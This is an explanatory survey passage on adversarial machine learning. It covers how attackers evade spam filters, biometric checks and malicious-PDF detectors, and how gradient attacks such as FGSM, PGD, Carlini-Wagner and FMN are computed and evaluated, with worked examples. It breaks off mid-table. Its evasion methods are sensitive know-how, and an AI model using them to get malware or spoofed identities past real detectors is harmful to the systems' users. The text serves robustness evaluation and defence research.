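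For rare events, *Dos and Don'ts* also recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, together with the share of malicious inputs caught. Precision depends heavily on the class proportions. A detector that catches 99% of malicious files and raises false alarms on 1% of legitimate ones has a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If only 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, the detector raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 files, so its precision is about 9%. An evaluator who reports precision should therefore set p(Y) to the proportions expected in use, even if the proportions in the collected data are different.

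Work on deep networks usually reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under an attack of one stated strength. This measure suits image recognition, where the attacker may alter a picture from any class and the standard test sets contain similar numbers of each. It is a poor fit for spam filters because nobody disguises legitimate mail to get it blocked. If the evaluator leaves that mail unaltered, robust accuracy has the fault shown in the table. Robust accuracy also covers only one point on the curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of this point can heavily bias a comparison. It recommends whole curves as the standard tool, while noting that they take a great deal of computation for large networks and data sets.

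### Eight spam filters that look the same

Biggio and colleagues applied the attack used on the six-word filter to real email. The messages came from a public collection made for TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which ran a yearly comparison of spam filters. The collection contains all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between April and July 2007, of which 50,199 were spam (Cormack and Lynam, 2007, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*).

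They trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and tested them on the next 10,000, to match real use, where filters learn from past mail and classify later mail. TREC's tests also presented the messages in chronological order, according to TREC's *Proceedings* (2007).

The designer in this experiment has to choose how to set the word weights and how many words to use. The weights can come from a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, or from logistic regression, which fits weights that predict the probability that a message is spam. Both produce linear filters. Each filter uses 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, selected by how informative each word is about the class, which makes eight filters in all. The attacker knows the words, the weights and the threshold, and can add or disguise up to n_max words of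 her choice in each spam message.

Without an attack, the eight filters had very similar AUC10% values, so an ordinary test would have given the designer no strong reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Even so, AUC10% reached zero for all eight filters somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, which means they would have caught no spam even if allowed to block a tenth of all legitimate mail.

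Part of the difference may come from how evenly a filter spreads its weight over the words. The six-word filter gave Spam B a score of 3.3, and the spammer needed only two changes because one word had a weight of 2.0 and another −1.6. If no weight had been larger than 0.5 in size, she would have needed at least seven. By 2010 researchers had proposed more even weights as a defence. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) reports tests on the same email collection and attributes the better security of two classifiers to their more uniform weights, which forced the attacker to change more words. The 2014 experiment did not isolate this effect, so it doesn't establish why the winning filter did better.

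A designer can also consider security when choosing the words. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* describes a method that adds words to a filter one at a time, judging each by the accuracy it brings and by how many changes a spammer would then need to evade the filter. In its experiment, also on the TREC collection, the method selected between 100 and 400 of 500 words for a linear SVM, which was then attacked with up to 20 changes per spam. Without an attack, these filters caught about as much spam at 1% false positives as filters built for accuracy alone, with no statistically significant differences. Under attack they always caught significantly more, including when the attacker didn't know the filter and planned her changes on a surrogate trained on only 500 emails.

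### Fake faces and fingerprints

Attack strength can be measured by something other than the number of changed features. In their other evasion experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested an identity check that uses a face and a fingerprint. A user claims an identity and presents both. For each trait, a program called a matcher scores how closely it resembles the one on file, and the system combines the two scores. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to fake both traits to get in.

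The data came from 517 people and consisted only of matching scores. For each matcher, each person had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores from comparisons with everyone else. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate how common each score was among genuine users and among impostors. For each trait, the system divides the first frequency by the second. It then multiplies the two ratios and accepts the user if the product is high enough.

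To simulate an attack, they replaced one of an impostor's two scores with a genuine user's score. This assumes a perfect fake, one that scores the same as the real face or finger, so they didn't have to make physical copies. They did this for every impostor in the test set and ran the test once with faked faces and once with faked fingerprints. They compared false acceptance rates, the share of impostors the system lets in, at the same threshold. Genuine users' scores don't change under this attack, so the same share of them is accepted.

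At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors when none used a fake, about 10% when they used a perfect fake face, and about 70% when they used a perfect fake fingerprint. One good fake can be enough because the system multiplies the ratios for the face and fingerprint scores. Suppose it accepts anyone whose product is at least 10. An impostor's fake fingerprint gets a score 500 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and her own face gets a score 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product is 500/20 = 25, so the system accepts her.

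Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption of a perfect fake might be too pessimistic, and later work confirmed this for many kinds of fake. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, examined the scores of physical fakes and found that they fell between those of impostors and those of genuine users. They model a fake's score as

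S_fake = α S_genuine + (1 − α) S_impostor,

where α varies randomly from one attempt to the next. If α is always 1, every fake is perfect, and if it is always 0, the fakes achieve no more than an impostor's own face or finger. As a measure of an attack's impact, they use the probability that α is greater than 0.5.

| Kind of fake | Impact |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint in alginate, or in silicone (2009 data) | 0.28% |
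| Fingerprint in gelatin | 12.33% |
| Fingerprint in latex, or in silicone (2011 data) | 35.67% |
| Face: wearable mask, or photo taken without the person's cooperation | 0.01% |
| Face: printed photo, taken with cooperation | 89.83% |
| Face: photo on a laptop screen, taken with cooperation | 98.75% |

The assumption of a perfect fake is thus far too pessimistic for fingerprints, even though people cooperated in making the moulds for the fakes in these data. It is nearly correct for a good photo on a screen. In the data model, the error is in p(X | Y, A) for manipulated samples, and its size depends on which fake the attacker can make.

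Biggio and colleagues then tested systems against fakes from two newer collections that they had not used to build the model. They set the thresholds to reject 2% of genuine users. When the systems combined scores as in the earlier experiment, they accepted actual fake fingerprints 37.8% of the time on average and actual fake faces 3.1%. A simulation of the most damaging known kind of fake face had predicted 51.8%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 70% and 10% in the earlier experiment, because that experiment used different people and matchers and because the new results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for the fingerprints.

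A designer who prepares only for perfect fakes may also choose a system that performs worse against ordinary impostors or weaker fakes. Biggio and colleagues instead measure attack strength by impact, simulate its full range from 0 to 1, and plot the results as a band. The error curves for the real fakes from the newer collections almost always fell within that band.

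## Computing the strongest attack on a classifier that is fully known

The spammer who attacked the six-word filter could find the best changes from its list of weights. A nonlinear classifier has no such list, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. Šrndić and Laskov thought this was why their PDF detector had withstood attacks in 2013, since an attacker would have to invert the complicated transformation it applied to a file's features. Biggio and Roli recall that Biggio's group read this and realised that an attacker could simply follow the gradient of g.

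Biggio and colleagues published the resulting attack the same year. It works on any classifier whose g is differentiable (has a gradient almost everywhere). Earlier methods covered only linear classifiers and classifiers whose legitimate or malicious region is convex (has no dents or holes). The attacker has perfect knowledge, so she can compute g and its gradient for any input.

### The problem to solve

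The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and looks for

x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

The attacker wants the lowest score she can get without moving the sample further than d_max from the original. The distance d should reflect how undesirable a change is to her. For example, it could be the number of words she alters in a spam email. She may also face other limits, such as pixels that must stay between black and white or features that can only increase.

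This is a maximum-confidence attack, because it makes the classifier as wrong as possible within the limit. In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change that brings g below 0. Biggio and colleagues chose maximum confidence so that the attack would still work after a small shift of the threshold. Biggio and Roli add that minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that a real attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop at the smallest one.

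With a fixed threshold, though, the two attacks would produce the same security evaluation curve if both searches were perfect. If any allowed change gets a file past the classifier, the smallest such change is within d_max, and the lowest g within d_max is below 0. The extra confidence from minimizing g matters when the threshold may change or when the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the classifier.

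### The algorithm

Biggio and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent, which lowers g in many small steps:

1. Start with x = x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of g at x and divide it by its length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Move x a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If x is now further than d_max from x₀, or breaks one of the other limits, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
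5. If the last step lowered g by less than a small tolerance, stop and return x. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 4 is called projection. If d is the ℓ2 distance, the attacker shortens her total change to length d_max without changing its direction. If a pixel value has risen above its maximum, she resets it to the maximum.

The stopping rule published in the paper would end the search after one step. It subtracts the old value from the new one and stops if the result is below the tolerance, but every successful step makes that difference negative. Step 5 gives what is presumably the intended rule.

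### Gradients for three classifiers

The gradient of a linear classifier g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b is the list of weights w at every point x, so the attacker can keep moving in the same direction until she reaches a limit.

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel is nonlinear. It scores a sample by how similar it is to certain training samples, the support vectors:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

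Here xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is +1 if that vector is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The exponential is the similarity. It equals 1 when x and xᵢ coincide and fades with distance, faster if γ is large. The gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

An attacker who moves against this gradient moves away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. Very distant support vectors have almost no influence on the gradient.

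Suppose an SVM has γ = 0.5, b = 0 and two support vectors with α = 1, a malicious one at (0, 0) and a legitimate one at (2, 2). The attacker's sample starts at (1, 0). Its squared distance from the malicious vector is 1, which gives a similarity of 0.607, and its squared distance from the legitimate vector is 5, which gives 0.082. So g = 0.607 − 0.082 = 0.52, and the classifier detects the sample. The gradient is

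−0.607 × (1, 0) + 0.082 × (−1, −2) = (−0.689, −0.164),

and its length is 0.708. With t = 0.5, the attacker moves to

(1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.689, 0.164) / 0.708 = (1.49, 0.12),

where g is 0.18. At this point the gradient is (−0.57, −0.32), so the second feature matters more than it did before. The next step takes her to (1.92, 0.36), where g is −0.11, and the sample gets through.

She has moved 0.99 in total. If d_max were 0.7, projection would pull the sample back to (1.65, 0.26), where g is 0.04 and the classifier still detects it. No other attack within that limit could evade detection either, because the boundary lies midway between the two support vectors, 0.71 from the starting point.

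Biggio and colleagues also give the gradient for a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit k adds up the features with its own weights v and passes the sum through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network then does the same with the outputs of the hidden units:

δₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼ xⱼ + bₖ), g = σ(Σₖ wₖ δₖ + b).

By the chain rule, the slope for feature i is

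∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ.

This g runs from 0 to 1, so the threshold is between those values, not at 0. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. So g is almost flat around a file that the network classifies as malicious with very high confidence. Step 2 stops this factor from affecting the length of the attacker's move, but the move still lowers g so little that the stopping rule can end the search at once.

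### Adding a density term

An SVM can have flat regions too. If γ is 5 instead of 0.5 in the two-vector example, g at the starting point is only 0.0067, because both similarities fade quickly. One step of 0.5 lowers g to 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search would stop there, on the malicious side of the boundary, even though the legitimate region is close by.

Biggio and colleagues trace the difficulty to regions that contain no data. Training has little effect on g there because there are no samples to misclassify. If the boundary encloses the malicious samples, an attacker who moves out in any direction will reach a region labelled legitimate. If it encloses the legitimate samples instead, most directions lead into empty space labelled malicious, and descent may stop where g is flat without reaching the legitimate region.

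Their remedy is to reward the attacker for getting close to known legitimate samples. She minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The sum is a kernel density estimate. It places a bump of width h on each legitimate sample and adds up the heights of the bumps at x, so it is large where legitimate samples are common. The algorithm stays the same, with F in place of g. Biggio and colleagues call the new term the "mimicry" component, after attacks that disguised hostile network packets as normal traffic.

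In the example with γ = 5, the attacker could use the legitimate support vector as her one known sample, with squared distance for d, h = 2 and λ = 1. From the same starting point, she now crosses the boundary on her second step, and after four steps g is −0.71. By then she has moved 1.98, which a d_max of 1 would not allow.

Increasing λ therefore gives the attacker a better chance of evading the classifier, but she usually needs more changes to reach the same score. At λ = 0, she follows the steepest descent of g and may get stuck. As λ grows, she relies more on imitating legitimate samples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, warn that the imitation term can also make her miss regions that the classifier labels "legitimate" but that contain no data, because it draws the search towards crowded regions. This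 hurts the attack most when d_max is too small for her to reach the nearest legitimate samples.

Imitation without the gradient of g can also fail. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 review of attacks on PDF detectors, describes an attack that only made malicious files more like benign ones. It reports that the attack evaded classifiers based on decision trees with high probability, but not SVMs with an RBF kernel.

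To choose λ, the attacker compares the sizes of the two slopes. The slope of the density estimate is proportional to 1/(nh), so the density term has almost no effect unless λ/(nh) is at least about as large as the range of g. The exact formula for this slope depends on the distance d. With the ℓ1 distance, each legitimate sample contributes the height of its bump times the signs of the entries of x − xᵢ. The published formula uses x − xᵢ itself instead of the signs, apparently by mistake.

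### Features that only take whole values

When features are counts, or record only whether something is present, most points on the path of gradient descent don't correspond to any real object. A step might, for example, add 0.3 of a word. The attacker could instead try every possible single change and keep the one that lowers F most, but with many features this takes a great many evaluations of F at each step.

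Biggio and colleagues use the gradient as a shortcut. The attacker takes the feature with the steepest slope and changes it by one unit in the direction that should lower F, provided the change is allowed. Because the slope describes only tiny changes, a one-unit change may overshoot a minimum and raise F. If it would, she skips that feature and tries the next steepest. Against a linear spam filter with λ = 0, this gives the same attack as going through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight.

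### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 features. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, treating 3 as the malicious class, and attacked a 3 that the SVM had classified correctly. They measured distance in ℓ1 and let the attacker change the pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about 2.5% of what it would take to turn an all-black image white. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels, so the attack reached this limit after 500 steps.

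With λ = 0, g fell quickly and the SVM soon classified the image as a 7, although it looked only faintly like a 7 to a person. The attack had succeeded by making the image less like a 3. With λ = 10, g fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

The experiment shows how the density term changes an image, but it gives little evidence of how often the attack works. It illustrates a single digit and a linear classifier, which plain descent was already enough to evade. Biggio and Roli later described these images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the 2013 paper describes the SVM as having a linear kernel.

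### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment used PDF files, which can carry embedded programs as well as text. Keywords inside the file mark what each part is. The detectors used the count of each keyword as a feature, with about 100 features on average. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public collection, and 500 benign files from the web, and randomly split them into training and test halves five times. They capped each count at 100 so that a few extreme files would not dominate.

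Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy because the format allows new versions to be appended. The attacker could therefore only increase keyword counts. The attack strength d_max, the most keywords she could add, ranged from 0 to 50. The measure was the false negative rate at a threshold that blocked 0.5% of benign files.

| Classifier | Plain descent (λ = 0) | With the density term (λ = 500) |
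|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Evaded less often at the same strength |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Holds out longer than the linear SVM | Evaded significantly more often |
| Neural network | Seems much more robust than either SVM | Evaded far more often than by plain descent |

The linear SVM failed at about the same attack strength regardless of C, the setting that controls how heavily training penalises errors. Because the SVM's gradient is constant, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", and would have switched to another only when the count reached 100. The density term hindered the attacker by drawing her away from a direct route that already worked.

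With an RBF kernel, plain descent sometimes stopped at a point that the SVM still labelled malicious. The density term drew the search towards legitimate files, where g was lower. But the attacker couldn't copy those files freely, because she couldn't reduce any count.

The neural network's result is the most useful for an evaluator, because it shows that a classifier can look secure merely because the attack's search failed. The network's g was almost flat far from the boundary, so the plain attack stopped almost immediately on many malicious files. When Biggio and colleagues added the density term, the search had a direction to follow and the apparent security largely disappeared, with the same network, files and limit on changes. An evaluator who ran only the plain attack might have chosen the network over both SVMs.

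An evaluator can't tell from one such curve whether adversarial examples are absent or the search has missed them. Biggio and Roli say that a security evaluation curve assures the designer that performance won't drop by more than a certain amount for changes up to a certain size. This holds if the search always finds the lowest g, which gradient descent guarantees only when g has a simple shape, such as a linear one. For other classifiers, the curve shows the damage that the attacks tried so far can do. The evaluator should at least run the attack with several values of λ and count the classifier as evaded on a file if any run succeeds.

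The attack needed little inside information, since an attacker who trained her own copy of the classifier on 100 files did only slightly worse than one who knew the classifier fully. Biggio and colleagues therefore question whether a detector can rely on keyword counts alone. They suggest training classifiers so that the region labeled legitimate fits tightly around the legitimate samples. An attacker would then have to imitate real files closely, which may be impossible if her file must also contain a working exploit. They expect such a classifier to raise more false alarms.

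### Is an RBF kernel a defence?

The RBF SVM performed better, which left open whether a designer could make one secure by choosing γ well. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested this on handwritten digits and spam, using gradient descent on the score without a density term. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps.

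For SVMs that tell 3s from 4s, the results changed dramatically with γ:

| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3s passed off as 4s | 4s passed off as 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. Han and Rubinstein concluded that a well-chosen γ can make an SVM much more robust to gradient-descent attacks without reducing its accuracy. On the spam data, the attack's success rate also fell as γ rose, though more gradually.

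They explain that, as in the two-vector example, when γ is large, similarity fades before the sample gets from one class to the other, so the search stalls in the gap between them. This weakens the attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples, as their later experiment shows. They trained SVMs with γ = 0.5 to recognise all ten digits by computing a score for each digit and picking the highest. Plain descent succeeded about 24% of the time. Following the gradient of the ratio between the two highest scores raised the success rate to 100%.

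The ratio works because it can vary steeply where the scores are nearly flat. In the two-vector example with γ = 5, both similarities and their difference are close to zero after the first step. But one similarity is about 22,000 times the other, and this ratio falls to 1 by the time the sample reaches the boundary. The method doesn't apply to classifiers with only two classes. On a different collection of digits, where the second-highest score was always negative, it reached only 71.2%, though this was higher than the 38.2% for plain descent.

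### Limits of the 2013 attack

The PDF experiment was small. Each test set had 500 files, about 250 of them benign, so a false positive rate of 0.5% amounts to roughly one file. The threshold, and therefore every point on the curves, depended on the one or two benign files that looked most malicious. Averaging over five splits helps, but all five drew on the same 1,000 files. The small sample probably doesn't account for the large differences between classifiers, but it might account for small ones.

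The original attack also handles only two classes. Biggio and Roli describe an extension in which the attacker raises the highest score among the wrong classes while lowering the score of the correct class. If she wants a particular wrong label, she raises that label's score relative to all the others.

A more serious restriction is that g must have a useful gradient. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, so its output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, therefore could not apply the 2013 attack directly to PDFrate, a public service that detected malicious PDFs using 1,000 decision trees. They instead computed their attacks on an SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate.

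The algorithm produces a list of feature values, which the attacker must then turn into a file. Biggio and colleagues changed the keyword counts and argued that making a matching PDF is straightforward. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey, lists this step's feasibility among the attack's assumptions, and reports that the attack and its variants have evaded detectors of malicious Windows, Android and Flash files as well as PDFs. For features that are harder to translate back, Biggio and colleagues propose altering the real object at every step so that its features come as close as possible to the next point on the path.

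Without such a check, a search can produce impossible feature values. Many of PDFrate's features depend on one another, and some have obvious limits that the algorithm doesn't account for. In one of Šrndić and Laskov's runs, the search ended with a file that had a size of −426,760 bytes and a PDF version number of −4.

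## The attacks used to test deep networks

An image network's features are the pixels themselves, so any list of values between 0 and 1 is a valid image. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient without ending at features that no real file could have. All but one of the attacks below assume perfect knowledge of the network, and the exception uses only the network's outputs.

### Two problems to solve

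A deep network computes a score zᵢ for each class i and chooses the class with the highest score. For an input x with correct label y, the margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

m(x) = z_y − max zᵢ, over all i other than y.

The margin does the job that g does in a two-class detector, since the network is wrong when it falls below 0. If δ is the change to the image, a maximum-confidence attack solves

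minimise m(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and a minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to m(x + δ) < 0.

Maximum-confidence and minimum-norm attacks must both keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A maximum-confidence attack gives robust accuracy at the chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack gives, for each image, the size of the smallest change it found that flips the label.

Biggio and Roli think a security assessment needs the maximum-confidence attack. They argue that results from minimal-change attacks only support claims about an average level of perturbation, while a designer needs to know how far performance can fall at a given attack strength. Two invented networks, each tested on five images, show why an average isn't enough. A distance of 0 means the network got the image wrong without any attack.

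| | Distances | Average | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.032 | 40% |
| Network B | 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.032 | 80% |

But the evaluator can also get the last column from the distances, by counting the images whose distance is greater than 0.03. The same method works for any other strength. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for measuring robustness (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021), because a single run gives the whole security evaluation curve, while a maximum-confidence attack needs a new run for each point. Biggio and Roli are co-authors of that paper.

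So the objection applies to evaluators who report only an average. Confident examples still have the advantage of surviving small changes to the classifier. Biggio and Roli point out that Carlini and Wagner used them to break several defences proposed against minimal examples.

### Many tiny changes and the single-step attack

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker's best move against a linear g is to change every feature by ε, as with the four-word spam filter. This lowers g by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the mean absolute weight is 0.05 and she changes each pixel by 0.1, g falls by

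784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

Each pixel contributes only a tiny part of this, but all the contributions have the same sign. If she instead chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight of size 0.05, g would typically move by only about 0.14. This is why a network can cope well with random noise and still fail under attack.

In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave in a largely linear way and are vulnerable for this reason. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the same move against a network:

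x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

J is a loss that grows as the network does worse on the correct label, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is 0). The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(zᵢ).

FGSM needs only one gradient. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, reproduce its best-known example, a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM changed each pixel by at most 0.007, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

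### Projected gradient descent

A single large step is the best move only if the slopes keep their signs along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the image back inside the limit if the step has left it. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) credit PGD to papers of 2017 and 2018 and call it the most popular way to test robustness. Biggio and Roli regard it as an independent rediscovery, since their group had used projected gradients against other classifiers in 2013. The main difference in the update is that PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which gives the steepest direction when ℓ∞ measures the change, while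 the 2013 attack divided the gradient by its length, which gives the steepest direction in ℓ2.

PGD is easy to work through by hand for a detector with two features and

g(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ − 0.5.

The sample starts at (1, 0.5), where g is 1.5. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5 and uses steps of 0.3. She wants to lower g, so she subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

1. The gradient is (2x₁, 2) = (2, 2), and both signs are positive. She moves to (0.7, 0.2), where g is 0.39.
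2. The gradient is now (1.4, 2), with the same signs, so the step leads to (0.4, −0.1). Both features have now changed by 0.6, which is too much. Projection moves the sample back to (0.5, 0), where g is −0.25, and it gets through.

FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step of 0.5, because neither slope changes sign within this limit. Now suppose that the limit is 2 and the features can take any value. FGSM then moves to (−1, −1.5), where g is −2.5. Changing the first feature does not lower g, because x₁² is 1, as it was at the start. PGD reaches (0.1, −1.5) after seven steps, where g is −3.49, close to the lowest possible value of −3.5.

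### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The minimum-norm problem is harder to solve by gradient descent, because its constraint depends on the network. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), moved the constraint into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where

f(x′) = max(max zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ), with i running over all labels except t.

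The attacker wants the classifier to output the wrong label t, and f is positive as long as some other label has a higher score than t. To keep the pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner write the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image and no clipping is necessary.

The constant c sets the size of the penalty for failing to get the label t. Suppose a change of size δ in a single feature reduces a rival label's lead from 1 to 1 − 2δ, so the attacker needs δ = 0.5 to eliminate it. With c = 0.1, the optimal solution is δ = 0.1, which leaves the rival label with a lead of 0.8. When c is 0.5 or more, the optimal solution is δ = 0.5. The right c differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search and runs again for each value it tries. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*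 (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, describes this one as powerful but often much slower than the others.

The parameter κ sets how far the score for label t must exceed the other labels' scores before the attack stops widening the gap. Setting κ = 0 minimizes the change to the input, while a larger κ produces examples that the classifier assigns to t with more confidence. The same attack can therefore serve both purposes that Biggio and Roli distinguish.

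### A fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor and colleagues avoid the search for c. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes projected gradient steps that lower the margin, and adjusts the limit ε before each one:

- If it has found no adversarial example yet, it sets ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x + δ)/‖∇m‖_q, the distance at which the margin would reach 0 if the network were linear. The norm q depends on the norm p that measures the change. It is ℓ1 when p is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 when p is ℓ2.
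- If the current image fools the network, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, or uses the smallest distance found so far if that is lower.
- If an earlier image fooled the network but the current one doesn't, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

The image thus crosses back and forth over the boundary as it approaches the closest point. γ and the step size shrink over the run, so the swings get smaller.

For the two-feature detector, g takes the place of the margin. At the start, g is 1.5 and the gradient is (2, 2), whose ℓ1 norm is 4, so the first estimate of ε is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If the gradient step is long enough to reach that limit, the sample moves to (0.625, 0.125), where g is 0.14, and the second estimate is 0.418. The true minimum is 0.419, from which the evaluator can tell that the detector fails at the limit of 0.5 used earlier and would have resisted attack at a limit of 0.4.

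Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps, and in most cases the changes it found were smaller than or similar to those found by four other attacks. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it only matched the best of them, and it sometimes did worse on robust networks, perhaps because their gradients were noisy or flat near the original image. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up on tuning the attack, starts with no limit on ε so that the search can explore freely at first.

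The same experiments show that a minimum-norm attack can make a network look much more robust than it is when the search fails. On an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, FMN found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.23, while the Carlini-Wagner attack found 4.22, even though Pintor and colleagues had chosen each attack's best settings for every image. An evaluator who ran only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have thought the network more than three times as robust. Every distance an attack finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, so when attacks find different distances, the smallest for each image is the one to report.

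### How settings weaken an attack

PGD also overestimates robustness if the evaluator chooses its settings badly. A poor choice of loss function can cause the largest overestimate. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to 1 − p_y, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong labels. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, that probability is 0.12. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it reduces the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. The computed gradient is then 0, so PGD does not move the image. The neural network in the 2013 PDF experiment was hard to attack for a similar reason.

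Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD achieved very little until they divided the scores by a constant. The margin avoids the problem in most cases, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), named after the usual term for a network's raw scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with i running over the wrong labels.

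z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if the designer multiplies the scores by 100. Han and Rubinstein used a ratio of scores against a flat SVM for much the same reason. Like theirs, this loss does not work with two classes, because it needs a third score.

The step size matters too. If α is a hundredth of ε and the attack runs for 10 iterations, no pixel can move more than a tenth of the permitted distance. If α is too large, the search keeps jumping over the best point. In the two-feature example with a limit of 2, steps of 0.3 leave x₁ switching between 0.1 and −0.2 without ever reaching 0, however many iterations the attack runs. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the values their own method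 reached. They warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

Their comparison on 43 networks suggests that the choice of loss matters more than the choice of step size. With the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step, the best standard version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing the fixed step with an automatic one lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping the fixed step and switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

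Restarts help because the search can get stuck at a poor point, and a new random start may lead elsewhere. If one run has a 20% chance of fooling the network on some image, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of fooling it at least once. Aiming at each wrong label in turn has a similar effect because it pushes the search in different directions. On networks for colour photographs, Croce and Hein got lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases when they aimed DLR at nine wrong labels than when they used five random restarts without a target label. The largest difference was more than 12 percentage points.

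### AutoAttack

These choices gave designers many ways to test their own defences too weakly, usually by accident. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the advice published by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate a defence poorly, so they proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance.

| Member | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
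| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Maximum confidence, any wrong label | 100 iterations |
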